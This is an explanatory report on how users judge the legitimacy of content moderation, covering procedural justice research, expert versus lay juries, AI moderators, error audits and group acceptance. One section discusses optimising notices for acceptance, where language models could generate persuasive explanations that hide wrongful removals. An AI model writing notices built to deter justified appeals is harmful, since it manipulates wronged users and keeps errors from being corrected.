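People whose posts were removed know how the platform treated them, but they also have a personal stake in the decision. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules. Nearly a third said they had thought the post was appropriate, and 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else. Only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. A tenth didn't know that Twitter had rules. A survey of readers would have missed these people, many of whom had a reason to object.

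People who report posts see a different part of the process from the people who wrote them. Someone who reports a threat, for example, may care most about whether the platform responds, which the threat's author is unlikely to mention. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report posts through one of 54 randomly assigned designs and then rate how fair the process was.

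Users who have posts removed and users who report posts are overlapping groups. *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of lecture notes, summarises a 2025 study of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler. Of the users whose posts Nextdoor had removed, 64% had also reported someone else's, and 48% of those who reported posts had had one of their own removed. About a third of the people in the removal survey didn't remember ever having a post removed, so a platform should survey users soon after the decision.

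Pan and colleagues surveyed bystanders because most users are never in a moderation dispute and an institution depends on the attitudes of the wider public. But bystanders often hear about a removal from the person whose post was removed. The experiment in *Who Can Say What* reproduced this by showing 1,586 people in three countries the moderation of a hateful post, followed by its author's public complaint. A platform comparing surveys over time should keep details like these the same in each survey.

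Surveys of current users also miss people who left after a ban or after harassment that the platform failed to stop. If those people are the least satisfied, measured acceptance can rise simply because they left.

### Why researchers expected the process to matter

Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, developed much of the theory of procedural justice. It holds that people judge how an authority treats them separately from what it decides, and that they accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the procedure seems fair. Katsaros and colleagues describe four criteria, which apply to the joke as follows:

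- Voice: the author can explain whom the joke is about.
- Neutrality: the platform applies the rule consistently and gives its reasons.
- Respect: the notice treats him courteously and doesn't call him a bigot.
- Trust: he believes the platform sincerely cares about users like him.

According to the theory, fair treatment has this effect because people take it as a sign that they belong to a group and have standing in it. When people deal with outsiders, they focus more on the outcome. Katsaros and colleagues therefore considered it an open question whether the theory would hold online, where a user may feel no bond with the company that removes a post.

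On Twitter, people's overall sense of fairness was more closely tied to their views of the procedure than to whether they agreed with the decision. On Nextdoor, the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure mattered about equally. The theory would suggest that the procedure matters more on Nextdoor than on Twitter, because Nextdoor users give their real names and volunteer neighbours often decide the cases. Disputes between neighbours may have larger consequences offline, which would make the outcome matter more.

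Both studies are correlational, and a person who agrees with a decision may remember the procedure as fairer than it was. The link between perceived fairness and compliance was also weak. Twitter users who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to break rules again (a beta of −0.05). On Nextdoor, perceived fairness predicted more visits and reports but not fewer removals.

### Who decides, and whether people agree

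Pan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of who makes a decision from the effect of its outcome. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. After a preliminary survey of 56 people, they chose nine posts that divided opinion, three of each kind.

The researchers recruited 93 US Facebook users for the main survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw four decisions, one each by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. The researchers randomly chose the post and whether it was removed or left up, and participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. Because juries are independent of the platform and represent its users, the researchers expected them to get the highest ratings.

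Expert panels did best instead:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel above algorithm | 1.81 | Yes |
| Expert panel above user jury | 1.68 | Yes |
| Expert panel above contractor | 1.02 | No |
| Contractor above algorithm | 0.78 | No |
| Contractor above user jury | 0.66 | No |
| User jury above algorithm | 0.13 | No |

With only 93 participants, the study could have missed a real difference of one point, so it doesn't show that people see experts and contractors as equally legitimate.

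Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. Participants said on a five-point scale whether the post should come down, and each step towards the actual decision added about 1.9 points to the legitimacy score, about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel. Legitimacy scores at the two ends of the scale differed by about 7.4 points, four times the difference between the panel and the algorithm. Agreement alone accounted for 27% of the variation in scores.

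The study also found no evidence that any process reduced the effect of disagreement. People who disagreed with a decision marked down the expert panel about as much as the algorithm. This result gives platforms little reason to expect that an expert panel will help people accept decisions they oppose.

Participants' comparisons of the four processes help explain the ratings. About half (51%) called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy and 34% called it the least trustworthy. Many thought it followed rules without an agenda but couldn't understand context. Participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 42% said groups are more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator. Few mentioned independence from Facebook as a reason for choosing experts or juries.

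The size of the agreement effect depends partly on the researchers' choice of posts that divided people, which makes agreement vary as much as possible. Agreement would probably matter less for spam. The experiment also varied who made the decision but not how the platform treated people. No participant lost a post, got an explanation or had a chance to respond, so it didn't test Tyler's four criteria. Its results are compatible with those from Twitter, where the people surveyed had been through the process themselves.

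### Expert and lay juries

In July and August 2023, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans about who should decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading" (*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, 2025). They told participants to imagine disagreeing with the decision. Each participant rated 20 decision-makers on five similar statements, from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The fairness statement was negative ("cannot be fair and impartial"), so the researchers reversed its score.

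| Decision-maker | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nationally representative jury of 30, tested for news knowledge, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, tested, with discussion | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of three | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury of three | 3.45 |
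| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The low rating for juries of users matches the earlier study, but these results show that good design can raise a lay jury's rating nearly as high as an expert jury's. More jurors, a knowledge test and discussion each raised the ratings, though 3,000 jurors did no better than 30. Discussion also raised the rating of subject-expert juries by 0.16, which kept them slightly ahead of the best lay juries. When participants chose between pairs of juries, the best lay and expert juries did about equally well.

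Republicans and Democrats differed mainly in their views of experts. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above small, untested lay juries. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the expert panels. A platform that looked only at the overall averages would miss this split.

The gap between experts and the algorithm was 1.2 points, or 20% of the scale's range, compared with 9% in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. The larger gap doesn't show that the process matters more when people disagree, because Martel and colleagues described only the decision-maker and showed no post, so participants had little else to judge by. They also only imagined disagreeing, which is easier than seeing a platform protect a post they find hateful.

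Participants rated the head of the company no higher than a coin flip. This fits Abiri's argument that court-like procedures can make people accept how a company moderates, but not that it should have the power to do so. However, the survey was about misleading content, where a health professional has obvious expertise. For the joke, people might disagree about whether the expert is a linguist, a human-rights lawyer or a gay man who uses the word.

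### Language models as moderators

In both experiments, participants knew the algorithm only from a brief description and didn't see a language model that could explain its decision and answer questions. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes a newer experiment, which Matthew Katsaros presented at a Stanford conference. Participants played users whose post had been removed. They rated language models below humans as moderators, but models that explained the decision and guided users through the rules could build trust. Bernard reports no sample size or effect sizes, so we can't tell how much trust the explanations added.

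Distrust of AI may be greatest in contested cases. Newswise's *Users Question AI's Ability to Moderate Online Harassment* describes an earlier Cornell study in which people questioned an AI moderator more than a human one when the content was ambiguous. The evidence is mixed, though, since Wang and Kim's experiment on hate speech found no overall difference between AI and human decisions.

Agreement with the outcome was also the most important factor in two countries outside the United States. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The experiment varied who made the decision (an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society organisation) and whether users could contest it. Neither had much direct effect on perceived legitimacy,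 but agreement with the outcome raised it in both countries.

Unexpectedly, perceived legitimacy was highest when people agreed with an algorithm's decision that they had a right to contest, but it fell significantly when they disagreed. Perhaps a right to appeal makes people expect the system to be right, or draws their attention to mistakes. Platforms should still offer appeals, because appeals can correct errors.

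Users may also agree with an AI system more often than they would guess. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), 863 registered users made 8,588 judgments about real comments from a US publisher's website, including personal attacks, hate speech and violence. Users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and their choices were closer to those of the publisher's AI system than to those of its professional moderators. The comparison is uneven because the AI only decided whether to publish a comment before review or hold it, while the professionals made the final decision. Barnoy cautions that agreement between users and a moderator does not make either right.

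### Reversal rate and error rate

Correctness must be measured separately, and the reversal rate is a poor substitute. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 6,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 5,000 removals, and reviewers correctly reverse 2,000. The reversal rate is 40% of appealed removals, although only 6% of all removals were wrong.

| | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
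| Reversed on appeal | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Upheld on appeal or never appealed | 4,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |

The reversal rate is 2,000/5,000, or 40%, and the error rate is 6,000/100,000, or 6%. A critic who quotes the 40% as an error rate overstates the true rate almost seven times. If the platform counts only the 2,000 reversals as errors, it gets 2%, a third of the true rate, because it misses the other 4,000 mistakes.

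The reversal rate can also change while the error rate stays at 6%. If a longer form discourages all but 1,000 users with strong cases, and 800 of them win, the reversal rate rises to 80%. If 5,000 people appeal but the reviewers defer to the software and reverse only 500 removals, the rate falls to 10%. The platform is then correcting fewer mistakes, even though the lower rate looks better. For the same reason, neither the 30% of contested decisions that platforms in the EU reversed nor the three-quarters that Appeals Centre Europe overturned measures how often platforms make mistakes.

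To estimate the error rate, the platform needs a random audit that includes removals nobody appealed. It could draw 1,000 of the 100,000 removals and have a careful panel judge them without seeing the original decision. The panel would find about 60 errors, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. To compare languages or rules with the same precision, the platform would need a sample of similar size for each.

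The audit should count contested removals separately from clear errors. If the panel reviews 1,000 removals, finds 60 clear errors and splits on another 80, the platform should report 6% clear errors and 8% contested decisions. Deciding the 80 by majority vote would make a disagreement about values look like a measurement of accuracy.

An audit of removals misses attacks the platform left up. Such attacks are rare, so the platform should sample more heavily where it expects them. Suppose it left up a million posts, of which 20,000 scored just below the removal threshold. Auditors check 500 of these and find 100 attacks, which suggests 4,000 in that group. They also check 500 of the other 980,000 and find one, which suggests 1,960 more. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single post, so the platform should enlarge that sample before reporting a total.

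### Average acceptance and the worst-off group

Suppose four-fifths of users belong to a majority group and one-fifth to a minority, and the platform is choosing between two decisions on a contested kind of post:

| | Majority accepts | Minority accepts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Decision B | 72% | 72% | 72% |

A's overall acceptance rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, compared with 72% for B. But B does better when the two are compared by the group with the lowest acceptance, at 72% to A's 20%. Among 1,000 users, switching from A to B would lose the acceptance of 144 people in the majority and gain that of 104 in the minority.

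The average gives those people equal weight, which is its main attraction. But if the platform uses it for every decision, the same minority can lose each time, leaving its members little reason to accept the system. B would also win if each minority member counted about 1.4 times as much as a majority member, so a platform can prefer B without ignoring the majority.

Judging decisions only by the group that accepts them least can produce absurd results. A third decision that 21% of each group accepted would rank above A, even though 79% of users rejected it. The rule also gives a veto to any group that refuses to accept criticism of itself. If the platform publishes both the average acceptance rate and the lowest group's rate, people can see the trade-off and the platform has to defend its choice.

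A survey needs to include extra people from small groups to measure their views accurately. A survey of 500 people that mirrors this population includes 100 from the minority, so the minority's 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The same survey would include only ten people from a group that makes up 2% of users. If a platform compares many such groups, one will probably have a low figure by chance, so the platform should repeat the survey before acting on the lowest result.

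### The danger of optimising for acceptance

A platform that rewards staff or trains models to increase acceptance may get more persuasive notices instead of better decisions. Language models make this easier because they can write and test thousands of explanations. In this invented example, a platform compares two kinds of notice, with 6% of removals wrong:

| | Accept a correct removal | Accept a wrongful removal | Overall |
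|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 58.8% |
| Persuasive notice | 70% | 60% | 69.4% |
| Faithful notice | 68% | 30% | 65.7% |

The persuasive notice has the highest overall score, but it discourages many people from making justified complaints. The faithful notice gives the real reason for the decision, so wronged users are more likely to recognise the mistake and appeal. The platform should therefore look at the gap between the first two columns, which grows from 20 to 38 points with the faithful notice and shrinks to 10 with the persuasive one.

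The random audit makes this comparison possible without removing anyone's post for an experiment. The platform can survey the users whose posts it audited before telling them the result, then restore the posts it removed wrongly. An audit of 1,000 removals would include only about 60 wrongful ones, and many users won't answer, so the platform would have to combine several audits.

Optimising for acceptance also rewards decisions that are popular but wrong. People are much more likely to accept a decision they agree with, so the easiest way to raise average acceptance is to give most people the decision they want. If most readers want the slur gone, the platform could gain acceptance by removing the joke, even though its own rules make an exception for friendly use. The users in Barnoy's study would have published most of the uncivil comments they saw, so following user opinion could also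 leave up attacks that the rules forbid.

These dangers are a good reason not to make acceptance the target, but acceptance is still worth measuring. Abiri argues that people who don't recognise an authority may resist it or withdraw, even if its systems perform well. Abiri proposes changing the institution as well as its messages. Public bodies that people already recognise would help set the rules, reasons would come in a form that people know, and there would be a credible second review.

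A platform can first set limits on errors and require notices that accurately explain each decision, then compare the remaining options by how well people accept the decisions. Acceptance should count for more when informed people disagree about values than when the facts and the rule settle the case. Even when values are in dispute, the people surveyed should include those whom each possible mistake would harm.

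### Figures to publish together

A platform should publish these figures for the same period, broken down by rule and language:

| Figure | Detail to publish with it |
|---|---|
| Error rates from random audits | Wrongful removals, missed violations and contested decisions, each with a margin of error |
| Reversal rate | The number of removals and appeals, and who reviewed them |
| Agreement with decisions | Separate results for authors, people who reported posts and bystanders |
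| Acceptance among people who disagree | The exact questions and the share of people who answered |
| Average and lowest group acceptance | The number of people surveyed in each group |
| Acceptance of correct and wrongful removals | The notice that users received |
| Later violations | The share of users who stopped posting or left |
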